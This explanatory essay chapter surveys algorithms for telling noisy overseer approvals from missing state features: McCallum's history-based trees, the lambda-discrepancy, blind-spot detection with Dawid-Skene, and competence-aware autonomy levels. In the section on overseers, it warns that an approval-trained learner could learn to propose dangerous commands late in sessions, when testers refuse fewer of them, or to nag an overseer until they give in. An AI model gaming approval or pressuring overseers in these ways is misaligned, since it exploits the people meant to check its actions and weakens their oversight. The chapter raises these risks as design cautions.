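This is essentially the test of door weight in the previous section, with returns in place of approvals, and it needs the same correction for the number of features tried. Another weakness is that it considers only one feature at a time. Suppose an overseer lets the robot enter offices only when they are empty and storerooms only when somebody is there to help. If all four combinations are equally common, the approval rate is 50% for offices, storerooms, occupied rooms and empty rooms. Neither feature matters on its own, so G would never split on either, although together they predict every answer.

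### Predicting observations or predicting reward

G can only choose among features in the current input. Lonnie Chrisman's perceptual distinctions approach (1992) also handles facts missing from that input. It builds a hidden Markov model, in which unseen states produce the learner's observations and each action leads from one state to another with some probability. The algorithm adds states when they help predict what the learner will observe next.

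Chrisman tested the algorithm on a simulated spaceship that had to dock with unreliable equipment. McCallum's *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* reports that some sensors gave wrong readings 30% of the time and some actions failed as often as 70% of the time. The algorithm needed almost 8,000 steps to learn the task. That is a lot of experience, but the result shows that a learner can find hidden structure in very noisy data.

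However, Wierstra and Wiering (2004) point out in *Utile Distinction Hidden Markov Models* that this approach can't separate places that look the same but carry different rewards. It may also use states to track distinctions that don't matter for the task. If the carpet in one corridor predicts the colour of the next corridor's walls, remembering the carpet improves the model's predictions but doesn't help with deliveries.

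Chrisman conjectured that an algorithm could not base its splits on reward instead. *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) disproved this with an algorithm that splits a state only when doing so helps predict future reward. ("Utile" means useful for that purpose.) For each state, the algorithm groups the returns from each action by where the learner had come from and calculates a confidence interval for each group. If two intervals don't overlap, it makes separate copies of the state for the different routes.

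In the row of squares, the learner enters the merged square either from square 1, with a return of 2,048, or from square 4, with a return of 4,000. Suppose random rewards along the way give each return a standard deviation of 1,500. After four visits by each route, the 95% intervals are about 580 to 3,520 and 2,530 to 5,470. They overlap, so the square stays merged. After ten visits by each route, they have narrowed to about 1,120–2,980 and 3,070–4,930, and the algorithm splits the square. (I.e. if the sample averages happen to match the true ones. In practice it might take somewhat fewer visits or more.)

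The algorithm solved several small mazes in which the learner could sense only the walls next to it, but it was slow. It also looks back only one step, so it can miss a distinction that depends on something further in the past.

Wierstra and Wiering's own algorithm predicts both observations and returns, and adjusting the weight on returns shows how much the returns help. The task was a maze where the learner again senses only adjacent walls. With no weight on returns, most runs failed to reach the target performance within 100 trials. The algorithm learned quickly with a weight of 0.2 and more slowly with 0.4, probably because the early returns reflected bad policies.

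A learner trained on approvals would naturally split a state when doing so helps predict the overseer's answer. A robot asking about doors doesn't need separate states for blue and grey carpets if the overseer treats them alike. But a learner that predicts only approvals will also learn any error its raters share. It can check for such errors using observations that don't depend on the overseer's judgement. Suppose a person opens the door whenever the overseer refuses the robot permission, and the robot can time how long the door takes to open. If the same feature predicts both refusals and slow doors, carelessness is unlikely to explain the refusals.

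Wierstra and Wiering split a state when its returns don't follow a bell curve, and fit a mixture of two to four bell curves to decide how many new states to make. Yes-or-no answers never follow a bell curve, so with enough data this test would split any state that had both approvals and refusals, even if the overseer answered at random.

### Splitting on history

McCallum's next algorithm, Nearest Sequence Memory, stores the learner's entire history instead of building explicit states. It finds the past moments whose preceding events best match the most recent ones, and averages the returns that followed. It learned a good but not quite optimal docking policy in under 1,000 steps, while Chrisman's algorithm took almost 8,000.

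McCallum's explanation for this applies equally to conflicting approvals. When the best matches have very different returns, the algorithm cannot determine whether the cause is noise or a real distinction. It should average all the matches if the cause is noise, but use only the closest few if the distinction is real. Borrowing labels from similar doors fails for the same reason.

McCallum (1995), in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*, added a statistical test to separate noise from hidden state. His algorithm, Utile Suffix Memory, still stores experiences but sorts them into a tree. Brafman and Shani (2004) describe the tree in *Resolving Perceptual Aliasing In The Presence Of Noisy Sensors*. The first level sorts experiences by the latest observation, the second by the action before it, the third by the observation before that, and so on. The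 ends of the branches serve as the learner's states. Below them, the algorithm keeps provisional branches that look further back, and it makes a branch official if its returns differ significantly from those of the state above.

The comparison uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose the delivery robot has a single state for closed doors and is considering whether to remember which building it came from. After trying to open doors it has these returns:

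- Coming from the library: 71, 75, 78, 82, 90
- Coming from the laboratories: 12, 18, 25, 31, 80

The gap is largest at 31, where it is 0.8, because four of the five laboratory returns and none of the library returns are at or below that value. If the building made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the robot keeps one state. If it collects ten returns from each building and the gap is still 0.8, the probability falls to 0.2%, and the robot splits the state.

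This test is less suitable for approvals because it becomes too cautious when there are only two possible answers. The gap is then the difference between the approval rates. If the overseer approved 11 of 15 doors in one group and 4 of 15 in the other, the test gives a probability of about 8%, while an exact test for yes-or-no counts gives about 3%.

U-Tree extends the same idea to individual features, so it can ignore most of an observation and remember only one detail of an earlier one. It can also test combinations of features by growing its provisional branches more than one level deep, so it may find rules like the one about offices and storerooms. In *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum tried U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway, where the learner steers between faster and slower trucks but can't control its speed. The learner loses 10 points for scraping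 a slower truck and 1 point whenever a faster truck is honking behind it, and otherwise gains 0.1.

The highway has more than 21,000 states and produces over 2,500 different observations. In some places the learner needs to remember three steps. Remembering three observations everywhere would require about 16 billion states, but U-Tree used 143. It also drove better than a policy that an expert had written by hand, but the expert spent only two hours on it, so the small size of the tree is the more impressive result.

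These early trees never remove a split, so a false distinction caused by a run of bad luck stays in the tree and keeps dividing the data. Dabney and McGovern (2010), in *Multi-Modal Utile Distinctions*, describe a descendant of U-Tree that can rearrange its branches as evidence comes in. This would be useful with human feedback, where a few careless answers can easily produce a false split early.

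### When the sensors are noisy too

The tests so far assume that the learner records its observations correctly, or at least make no allowance for errors. But a robot may misread the size of a door. If half of all doors are heavy and its sensor is right 85% of the time, then 15% of the doors it records as light are really heavy. A consistent overseer will refuse those, so the robot will see a 15% refusal rate where it expected none, and could easily attribute its sensor's errors to the overseer.

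Brafman and Shani studied the combination of look-alike places and noisy sensors in two mazes. Their learner has four sensors, each detecting whether there is a wall on one side. Utile Suffix Memory can use history to separate places that look alike, but when a faulty reading makes one place look like two, it stores the experiences separately and learns little from the rare ones.

Noisy Utile Suffix Memory stores each experience in several places in its tree, weighted by how likely the sensors were to produce that reading there. In the door example, an answer about a door that reads as light would count 0.85 towards light doors and 0.15 towards heavy ones. The algorithm still uses only exact matches to decide when to split a state. Using the weighted experiences for that as well raised rewards slightly but produced a much larger tree.

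Each algorithm ran for 50,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the reward per step over the last 5,000.

| Accuracy of each sensor | All four correct | Maze 1: original | Maze 1: noisy version | Maze 2: original | Maze 2: noisy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.75 | 1.72 |
| 95% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 85% | 52% | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

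The new algorithm makes little difference until the sensors are quite unreliable. At 85% accuracy it earns 85% more reward in the first maze and 23% more in the second, but that is still only about half of what it would earn with perfect sensors.

In the first maze at 85% accuracy, a simpler learner that always remembers two steps earned 0.75, more than the original algorithm. The same method earned only 0.05 with a memory of three steps, so its success depends on knowing the right memory length in advance.

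To compute the weights, the learner must also know how accurate its sensors are. A developer can measure a door sensor's accuracy by testing it on known doors, but there are usually no known correct answers to test an overseer against.

### Comparing two estimates of value

All of these algorithms look for a particular split. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) instead first measures whether the state is missing information, then looks for what is missing.

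Their measure compares two standard ways to estimate the value of an action. The Monte Carlo method averages the returns that actually followed. One-step temporal difference learning adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state, which is only valid if that state contains everything relevant to the future. A parameter λ moves between the two methods, from 0 for the one-step method to 1 for Monte Carlo. The *λ-discrepancy* is the size of the difference between the two sets of estimates:

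Λ = ‖Q(λ₁) − Q(λ₂)‖

where Q(λ) lists the estimated value of every action in every state.

The row of squares gives a simple example. Suppose the learner always moves right from square 0, so it visits squares 2 and 5 equally often. The Monte Carlo value of the merged square is the average of 2,048 and 4,000, or 3,024. For the one-step method, call the value V. Half of the time the next square is 6, worth 5,000. The other half it is square 3, which is two steps from the merged square and so worth 0.64V. Then

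V = 0.8 × (0.5 × 5,000 + 0.5 × 0.64V)

which gives V ≈ 2,688. The two methods disagree by 336 points. If the learner can tell the squares apart, both methods give 2,048 for one and 4,000 for the other, and the discrepancy disappears.

Random rewards don't create a discrepancy by themselves, because with enough data they average out in both estimates. This makes the measure attractive for separating noise from missing context. Allen and colleagues proved that the discrepancy is zero if the learner's state contains everything relevant, and that if any policy produces a discrepancy, almost every policy does.

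Their T-shaped maze shows why the theorem includes "almost". The learner sees a blue or red square at the start, walks down a corridor, and must turn up if the square was blue and down if it was red. Suppose a correct turn earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, with no discount for delay. A learner without memory turns up with the same probability p whichever color it saw. The Monte Carlo value of starting on blue is then p, but the one-step method gives 0.5, because it passes the value back through a junction that looks the same for both colors. The two values are equal only if p is exactly 0.5, so even a slight bias toward one turn reveals the problem.

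Some problems stay hidden under every policy, though Allen and colleagues think these are rare. In one they constructed, the learner sees two colours in turn, and the right action depends on whether the colours match. Every observation has an average return of zero, so the two methods agree. Giving the learner one random bit of memory is almost always enough to make the methods disagree.

The measure can also guide learning. Allen and colleagues trained neural networks with memory on four large tasks, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only nearby squares. Each network made two value estimates with different λ and was penalised for the difference between them, which pushed it to remember whatever made the estimates agree. Across 30 runs, the penalty improved learning speed and final performance on all four tasks. In one task, a rover must find valuable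 rocks with an unreliable sensor, and networks without the penalty learned to leave immediately for a safe 10 points and never improved. On small classic problems, the penalty made little difference because the ordinary network was already close to optimal.

The λ-discrepancy can't detect the simplest kind of missing feature in approvals. If the robot asks about one door and the episode ends with the overseer's answer, there is no next state to estimate, so both methods average the answers. They agree whether the refusals come from heavy doors or from carelessness. A longer episode doesn't help if the weight of each door is unrelated to anything the robot saw earlier. Allen and colleagues proved that when hidden situations always occur in fixed proportions, as they do here, the problem is equivalent to one with random outcomes and no missing information.

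That conclusion is right for a learner limited to its existing sensors, since no amount of memory would help it, but it would mislead a developer who could install a weight sensor. Repeated questions about the same door would show the need for that sensor, as in the previous section, but the λ-discrepancy would not.

### From rewards to an overseer

Splitting on history should also work well for AI agents that take many steps. In the earlier example of the private invoices file, a well-informed overseer's refusals would seem inconsistent if the agent recorded only "send file", but a tree like U-Tree could find the earlier step that explains them.

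The amount of data these algorithms need is a serious obstacle. A simulated learner can take 50,000 steps overnight, while an overseer who answers 100 requests a day would need 500 days to give that many answers. Real systems will have to start with a short list of plausible features or rely on far weaker evidence than these experiments had.

The other difficulty is that a human overseer's answers can shift even while the learner's policy stays the same. Averaging out random rewards, as in the maze tests, relies on the assumption that each state's returns come from the same distribution throughout for a given policy. Even in simulation, that distribution changes as the policy improves, so Wierstra and Wiering fitted their model only to the last 12 trials to keep old returns from skewing it.

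Anthropic's testers, for example, became less careful as a session went on, and their refusals of dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5%. A learner that compared 95% confidence intervals would need about 94 dangerous commands from early in the session and about 94 from late in it to detect that drop. It would then split the state on how long the session had lasted. The split would predict approvals, so more data would strengthen the evidence for it. But a learner that took approval as its reward would learn that the best time to propose a dangerous command is late in the session, when testers refuse fewer of them.

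Overseers also react to the learner. In a maze, history only helps the learner work out where it is, but a person who has already refused twice may give in the third time just to stop the requests. "Asked twice before" would then predict approval very well, and the learner would be rewarded for nagging. Fatigue and repeated requests are worth using to estimate how reliable an answer is, but a designer should keep them out of the features used to decide whether an action is acceptable.

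## Finding blind spots from a simulated overseer's conflicting labels

A learner can use conflicting approvals without knowing their cause. If it knows that its usual action is sometimes wrong in a certain state, it can ask for help whenever it reaches that state. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues tested this idea in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using learners that had trained in a simulator and then had to act in a world with a feature the simulator lacked.

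In the paper's example, a self-driving car trains in a simulator that contains no ambulances. On a real road the car can't tell an ambulance from any other vehicle, so it keeps driving when it should pull over, and more practice in the simulator won't help. An overseer who sees the whole road labels some of the car's actions acceptable or unacceptable. The car then uses these labels to predict where else it is likely to go wrong.

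A *blind spot* is a state that covers at least one situation in which the learner's action is unacceptable. If π(s) is the action the learner takes in state s, then s is a blind spot when

A(x, π(s)) = 1 for at least one situation x that the learner sees as s

where A is 1 if the overseer finds the action unacceptable and 0 otherwise. It doesn't matter how rare the bad situation is, so one ambulance among a thousand vans is enough.

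Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots are correlated with features the learner has, because it needs some observable clue to predict them in unlabelled states. For example, a car that can't recognise ambulances may still learn that its blind spots tend to involve large vehicles.

### Two sources of misleading labels

Aliasing makes approvals misleading. If the overseer approves of the car driving past 19 vans, the state "large vehicle nearby" looks safe, though the twentieth vehicle may be an ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this "state representation noise", but the overseer would give all 19 approvals again, so it isn't label noise as defined earlier. A state can be a blind spot however many approvals it has, and a single refusal proves that it is one, provided the overseer never refuses by mistake.

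The learner can make mistakes when it has to infer refusals. Watching a car constantly is tiring, so an overseer may prefer to drive while the learner compares each of the overseer's actions with what it would have done. If the learner counts every difference as a refusal, it will record many false ones, because two different actions can both be acceptable. For example, an overseer who waits behind a slow truck may also find overtaking it acceptable. These false refusals are *action-mismatch noise*, and they are more common with a lenient overseer, who would have accepted more of the actions that differ.

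### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The learner now has several conflicting labels for each state and must infer which states are blind spots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use an algorithm that Dawid and Skene introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They devised it for medical records, where observers make errors and the true answers are unknown.

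We need to know which states are blind spots to count how often blind spots and safe states get refusals, but we also need those rates to work out which states are probably blind spots. The algorithm therefore starts with a rough guess at the true labels and alternates between the two calculations until the numbers stop changing. It stores the rates in a *confusion matrix*, which here has one row for safe states and one for blind spots, each showing the share of approvals and refusals.

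Suppose the delivery robot records only which building a closed door is in, and has watched the overseer deal with ten doors in each of four buildings. It counts a refusal whenever the overseer did something other than open the door. Its first estimate of the probability of a blind spot is the share of refusals.

| Building | Apparent refusals out of 10 | First guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
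| Library | 0 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Gym | 1 | 10% | 1.6% |
| Museum | 2 | 20% | 6.9% |
| Laboratories | 6 | 60% | 97% |

The algorithm estimates the share of blind spots as the average of the first guesses, 22.5%. To get the refusal rate for blind spots, it weights each building's answers by its first guess. This gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.1 weighted refusals out of 9 weighted answers, or 46%. The remaining weight goes to safe states, which have 4.9 refusals out of 31 answers, or 16%.

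The algorithm then uses these rates to revise its guesses. For the laboratories, it compares

- blind spot: 0.225 × 0.46⁶ × 0.54⁴
- safe: 0.775 × 0.16⁶ × 0.84⁴

With unrounded rates, the first number is about 29 times the second, so the probability of a blind spot rises to 97%. The museum's probability falls to 7%, then to about 2% after further rounds. The algorithm in effect treats one or two refusals in ten as normal for a safe building, given that the overseer sometimes does things differently.

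When the overseer judges the robot's own actions directly, Ramakrishnan and colleagues fix the safe row of the matrix at 100% approvals and 0% refusals, so the algorithm has to estimate only the share of blind spots and the refusal rate within them. If the answers in the table were direct judgments, the algorithm would be certain after one round that the gym, the museum and the laboratories were blind spots. Even the library, with ten approvals out of ten, would end up with a 10% chance of being one. The same 40 answers therefore yield either one blind spot or three, depending on whether the algorithm assumes that a safe state can get a refusal.

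### Catcher and FlappyBird

In the experiments, the overseer was a program that had learned the best policy with access to the missing feature. A strict overseer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one also accepted actions that weren't much worse.

In Catcher, the learner moves a paddle towards falling fruit. The simulator contains only good fruit. In the "real" version, some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad, and the learner loses 100 points for being directly underneath it. The learner can see where a fruit is but can't tell whether it is good or bad. In FlappyBird, the learner steers a bird between pipes and has learned to fly high as it approaches them. In the "real" version, some pipes are copper, which the learner can't distinguish from steel, and it loses 100 points for flying high near the copper ones.

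After estimating which labelled states were blind spots, the learner trained a classifier to extend the estimates to other states. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could achieve high accuracy by labelling every state safe. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the blind-spot examples until the two classes were balanced. They then set the cutoff so that the share of states the classifier marked as blind spots matched the share Dawid-Skene had estimated.

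They compared Dawid-Skene with a majority vote in each state and with a classifier trained on all the raw labels. The learner had inferred these labels from differences in action. When the labelled situations were a random sample, Dawid-Skene did much better than both. The majority vote labelled most states safe, because even blind spots usually get more approvals than refusals. But with demonstrations from a lenient overseer, Dawid-Skene did no better than the majority vote.

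The next table gives F1 scores in Catcher for each kind of feedback. F1 combines the share of states the learner marks that are blind spots with the share of blind spots it marks, and is high only when both shares are high. "Seen" states are those with labels.

| Situations labelled | Source of the label | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
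| Random sample | Direct answer | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random sample | Difference in action | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Overseer's demonstrations | Direct answer | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Overseer's demonstrations | Difference in action | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Learner's attempts, with corrections | Direct answer | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

The choice of situations mattered far more than the accuracy of the labels. With a strict overseer, replacing inferred refusals with direct answers made almost no difference, while replacing a random sample with demonstrations halved the score. The near-perfect scores came from random samples and are the least realistic, since Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a person wouldn't give feedback at randomly chosen moments.

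The worst score, 0.084, comes from demonstrations in which a lenient overseer reviewed every difference. An expert moves away from bad fruit early, so the demonstrations contain almost no examples of a paddle close to bad fruit. The overseer then approved most of the remaining differences, so the algorithm had too few refusals to estimate how common blind spots are.

### Asking for help at predicted blind spots

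A learner may still avoid the worst mistakes even if its classifier is mediocre at predicting blind spots. In the final test, the learner followed its simulator policy except where the classifier predicted a blind spot, and there it asked the overseer for the best action. These are the average rewards in FlappyBird and how often the learner asked.

| Feedback used to find blind spots | Strict: reward | Strict: asked | Lenient: reward | Lenient: asked |
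|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| None, never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, direct answers | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, differences | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

Corrections from a lenient overseer gave the best result. By asking 14% of the time, the learner recovered 58% of the reward it would have gained by always asking. That is a good result for the overseer's effort, but a score of −125 still means the bird often flew high past copper pipes.

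A learner trained on demonstrations with direct answers from a lenient overseer scored 57 points lower than one that never asked for help. According to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the review had marked the early states where the expert flies low as safe, so the learner didn't ask there and flew high. This explains why it got so little help, but not why it scored below a learner that got none, and the gap may be partly chance. Training on unreviewed differences between the learner's and the expert's actions worked better because it made the learner too cautious, and caution raises the score in this game. The researchers' cutoff for asking weighted needless questions and missed blind spots equally, so a developer who worries more about accidents could lower it and accept more questions.

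### Which situations get labelled

Two years later, the same team returned to these problems in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020). They found that expert demonstrations in Catcher produce two kinds of safe state. On the left of the screen, where all the fruit is good, the expert and the learner always agree. In safe states elsewhere, they sometimes differ harmlessly. Dawid-Skene assumes that all safe states have the same refusal rate, so it grouped the harmless differences with the blind spots and classified only 48% of states correctly.

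When the overseer instead picked at random among acceptable actions, harmless differences appeared in every safe state. The safe states then looked alike, and classification accuracy rose to 93%. But the average reward fell from 45 to −10, because the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were and the learner asked 15% of the time instead of 29%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the learner that did worse in the game. Combining expert and varied demonstrations worked better than using varied ones alone. A third of the labels came from expert demonstrations and were used to estimate how common blind spots were, and the rest came from varied demonstrations and were used to locate them.

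Corrections leave a different gap because a careful overseer stops the learner before it reaches the most dangerous states, so those states never get a label. If the learner later starts in one, it hasn't learned to ask the overseer. To address this, the researchers estimated where the learner would have gone next and extended each refusal a few steps along that path. This raised the rewards in both games, although it can also mark some safe states as unsafe.

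A learner can also choose which situations to ask about. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a robot that groups similar states and asks more questions in the groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It also chooses the form of each question, from a simple approval to a full demonstration, weighing how much it expects to learn against the person's effort. They assume the answers are always accurate. With a careless overseer, the robot might ask more questions in the groups with the most slips, since a slip contradicts its predictions as much as a missing feature does.

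### Does one refusal prove a blind spot?

Fixing the refusal rate for safe states at zero is harmless if the simulated overseer never makes mistakes. But if a real overseer mistakenly refuses 5% of acceptable actions, a learner that visits a safe state 30 times has a 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 0.79, probability of receiving at least one refusal. A single refusal is enough for it to mark the state as a blind spot. If 50 of 1,000 states are blind spots and the learner visits each state 30 times, it will wrongly mark about 746 of the 950 safe states, and at most about 6% of the states it marks will be blind spots.

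More feedback makes this worse. After 100 visits, 99.4% of safe states have had at least one mistaken refusal. That share stays below 5% at 30 visits only if the overseer makes no more than about one mistaken refusal in 600.

Some overseers may be that reliable at not refusing safe actions, because most of the errors described earlier were mistaken approvals. Users of Anthropic's coding agent refuse 3% of its prompts. If a tenth of those refusals were mistakes, a safe state would have about a 9% chance of receiving at least one mistaken refusal in 30 visits. If all the refusals were mistakes, the chance would be 60%.

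Ecologists have the same problem when they treat a single sighting as proof that an animal lives somewhere. In *Determining Occurrence Dynamics when False Positives Occur*, Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2013) mapped wolf packs in northern Montana from hunters' reports over a five-week season. Where there were the most hunters, an area without a pack had more than a 50% chance of a false report each week. Even at 50%, 97% of such areas would have at least one false report over the season. In poor habitat, a standard method that treated every report as true put the share of areas with wolves at three to six times the estimate that corrected for false reports.

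The damage is sometimes smaller. In a survey of pikas, small relatives of the rabbit, *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species* (2023) found that surveyors wrongly recorded calls 4.3% of the time on average, and that ignoring these errors raised the estimated share of occupied sites by only 9%.

Miller and colleagues corrected the wolf map by adding a smaller set of certain observations from packs with radio collars. A learner could similarly have the overseer carefully reconsider a sample of refusals. The share that the overseer withdraws shows how often a safe state gets a refusal, and that rate can replace the zero in the matrix. Without any certain cases, the data may not be enough to determine the rates. *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* reports that a similar two-class model fits equally well with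 different values until the researcher restricts them. For example, swapping the names "safe" and "blind spot" along with their rates does not change the fit.

Rare blind spots are hard to find even when the robot knows the overseer's error rate. Suppose 2% of the doors in a building are heavy, and the overseer always refuses heavy doors and mistakenly refuses 5% of light ones. The refusal rate there is about 7% instead of 5%, and the robot would need roughly 900 answers from that building to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Dawid-Skene has the further problem that it fits a single refusal rate to all blind spots, while this one's rate is much closer to that of a safe state.

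The algorithm also assumes that the labels for a state are independent given whether the state is a blind spot. Labels from the same drive violate this assumption, since a single ambulance can produce 20 refusals in a row. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) studies panels of language models that share mistakes because they share training data, and shows that dropping independence leaves only upper and lower bounds on the error rates. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead models the dependence, which requires further assumptions about the form it takes.

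### Allowing for human error

In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (2019), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues no longer assume that the overseer is perfect. The learner can perceive many features but has learned to ignore those that never mattered in its simulator. It first looks for ignored features that help predict the human's actions, and discards any that add nothing to the features it already uses. When its action differs from the human's, it checks whether one of the remaining features is present. If one is, such as a nearby ambulance, it records a blind spot of its own. Otherwise it attributes the difference to human error.

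This is a direct rule for telling rater noise from missing context, and it worked well in simulation. On a simulated highway, the learner handed control to the human near ambulances and mostly kept it otherwise, and it performed close to the best possible handover policy. Without feature selection, the learner treated red trees, which had not appeared in its simulator, as a sign of danger and let the human drive all the time.

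However, the rule attributes to human error anything the learner hasn't recorded. If no available feature is correlated with ambulances, the rule will count it as an error every time the human pulls over for one. If the learner has a detector that detects 30% of ambulances, it can hand over control for those, but it will drive past the rest.

Another approach is to estimate the noise rate and the missing features together. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, consider an observer who knows the task perfectly and watches an actor make mistakes. Their model calculates how probable the mistakes are for every combination of unseen features and noise rate. In a simulated world where the actor couldn't see colour, the model gave the correct explanation a probability of 70% after 100 observations.

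The model estimated the noise rate at 40% when the true rate was 10%, but including the estimate was still worthwhile. When the researchers fixed the rate at 1% for an actor who slipped 30% of the time, the model counted the slips as extra blind spots. A learner makes the same mistake if it takes every refusal as proof of a blind spot.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested the model on people cooking from memory in a mock kitchen with unlabelled salt and sugar. About 7% of the participants' actions were errors with those two ingredients, and 17% were other errors. The model identified exactly the right pair of unseen ingredients about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. It did very badly with the noise rate fixed at 1%, and only slightly better with the rate fixed near its true value than when it had to estimate the rate itself. They accept that when people make many errors,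 it can be impossible to tell a blind spot from noise.

### Marking a state instead of splitting it

Marking a state for help requires less evidence than splitting it, because the learner only needs to know that its action there is sometimes wrong. To split the state, it also needs a feature that separates the good situations from the bad, and it has to learn the right action for each. This is why Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose to have the learner ask for help or hand over control. For example, a car that can't tell ambulances from vans can't learn when to pull over, and if it changes its policy anyway, it may start pulling over for vans.

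A wrong mark is also usually less harmful than a wrong split. If the robot wrongly marks a building, it asks some unnecessary questions, and the answers give it more evidence about that building. If it wrongly decides that only blue doors are heavy, it will open heavy doors of other colours without asking, and there may be nobody around to correct it.

That advantage disappears if the learner marks too many states. A learner that mistakenly marked 746 safe states would query its overseer almost constantly, which could make the overseer as careless as Anthropic's testers became.

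Even a correctly marked blind spot keeps taking up the overseer's time. If the robot records only "closed door", that one state is a blind spot, and the robot has to ask at every closed door on campus, including the 70% that are light, until it can tell which ones are heavy.

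## Adding features when a simulated overseer looks inconsistent

The robot could ask less often if its planner could distinguish heavy doors from light ones. Its sensors may already record each door's size, colour and handle, but its planner uses little of this, because every added feature multiplies the number of states it has to plan for. Basich, Svegliato, Zilberstein and colleagues developed a method that uses an overseer's conflicting answers to choose which unused features to add. They first described it in the 2020 paper with the door example, then revised it in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (2021) and again in *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022).

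### Levels of autonomy

The method adds to the *competence-aware system*, an earlier design by Basich and colleagues in which the robot has four levels of autonomy and its current level determines what feedback it can get.

| Level | What happens | Possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | The overseer does the task | None |
| Verified | The system asks before it acts | Approval, disapproval |
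| Supervised | The system acts while the overseer watches | Override, no signal |
| Unsupervised | The system acts alone | Usually none |

The *feedback profile* is a model, trained on past signals, that predicts how likely each signal is for a given state, action and level. The system's *competence* for an action is the level that would be optimal if these predictions were perfect. Competence therefore depends on the overseer as well as the robot. If an overseer always refuses to let the robot open a certain door, wrongly believing that it can't, the system's competence for that action is low.

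A missing feature can make the system choose a level of autonomy with a higher penalty than necessary. In a driving simulation by Basich and colleagues, the penalty is 10 points when the overseer drives, 1 when the overseer supervises, and 0 when the car drives alone. Each override adds 10 points. If the overseer overrides 30% of the car's attempts to pass a parked truck, the average penalty for supervised attempts is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. If those overrides happen only in snow and the car's model includes snow as a feature, the car can hand over in snow and pass the truck alone the rest of the time. The average penalty then falls to 3 points, and nobody has to watch the other 70% of attempts.

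The car needs the overseer's permission before it first acts unsupervised in a state. On simulated city routes, it gets permission if the likelihood of an override is below 15%. If that likelihood is averaged over all weather, and only 10% of attempts happen in snow, the car will get permission to pass trucks unsupervised even in snow. After that, it gets no more feedback that could reveal the mistake.

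### How the algorithm finds a missing feature

A state is *indiscriminate* if, for at least one action, the feedback profile doesn't predict any signal with the confidence the designer requires, say 95%. A *discriminator* is one or more unused features that improve the profile's predictions by at least a chosen margin.

Suppose the robot has asked about 40 closed doors and received 28 approvals and 12 disapprovals. The algorithm takes these steps:

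1. List the indiscriminate states. The likeliest signal for a closed door is approval, at only 70%, so this state is on the list.
2. Remove any state whose answers a consistent overseer could easily have given. If approval were always right and the overseer slipped 5% of the time, 12 or more disapprovals would happen less than once in a million times. It is even less likely that disapproval was always right and the 28 approvals were slips. The state stays on the list.
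3. Pick a state from the list at random, and split the feedback into training data and held-back data. With a quarter held back, the robot trains on 30 of these answers and tests on 10.
4. Rank the unused features by how well they predict the training answers for this state. If all 9 refused doors are heavy and all 21 approved doors are light, size has a perfect correlation with the answers. If 8 of the refused doors and 3 of the approved doors are blue, colour has a correlation of 0.71.
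5. Train a new feedback profile for each of the best candidates, and choose the one that best predicts the held-back answers.
6. If that profile beats the current one by the required margin, add its feature to the planner's state. "Closed door" becomes "closed light door" and "closed heavy door".

Each run adds at most one discriminator, so the system repeats the process as more feedback arrives.

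The 2020 version lacks step 2 and requires only the minimum of 30 answers. The simulated overseer answers at random 5% of the time. When the choice is between approval and disapproval, half of those random answers are right, so about 2.5% of all answers are wrong. Even if nothing is missing from a state, there is a 17% chance of two or more wrong answers in 30, enough to push the observed share of right answers below 95%. Step 2 removes these false alarms, since an overseer who slips 5% of the time would slip at least twice in 30 answers about 45% of the time.

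In the published description of this step, the pseudocode keeps a state if the probability of its answers is below a threshold, but the accompanying text has "at least" instead of "below". The pseudocode must be right, because the purpose is to exclude states that chance can explain. The formula also appears to use the probability of the whole set of answers, which shrinks with every answer even if nothing is missing. For example, a particular sequence of 95 approvals and 5 slips has a probability of about 2 in a billion, even though a 95% reliable overseer should produce about that many slips. Using the probability of *at least* that many slips, as in the example above, avoids this problem. Either way, the result depends on the noise rate that the designer assumes.

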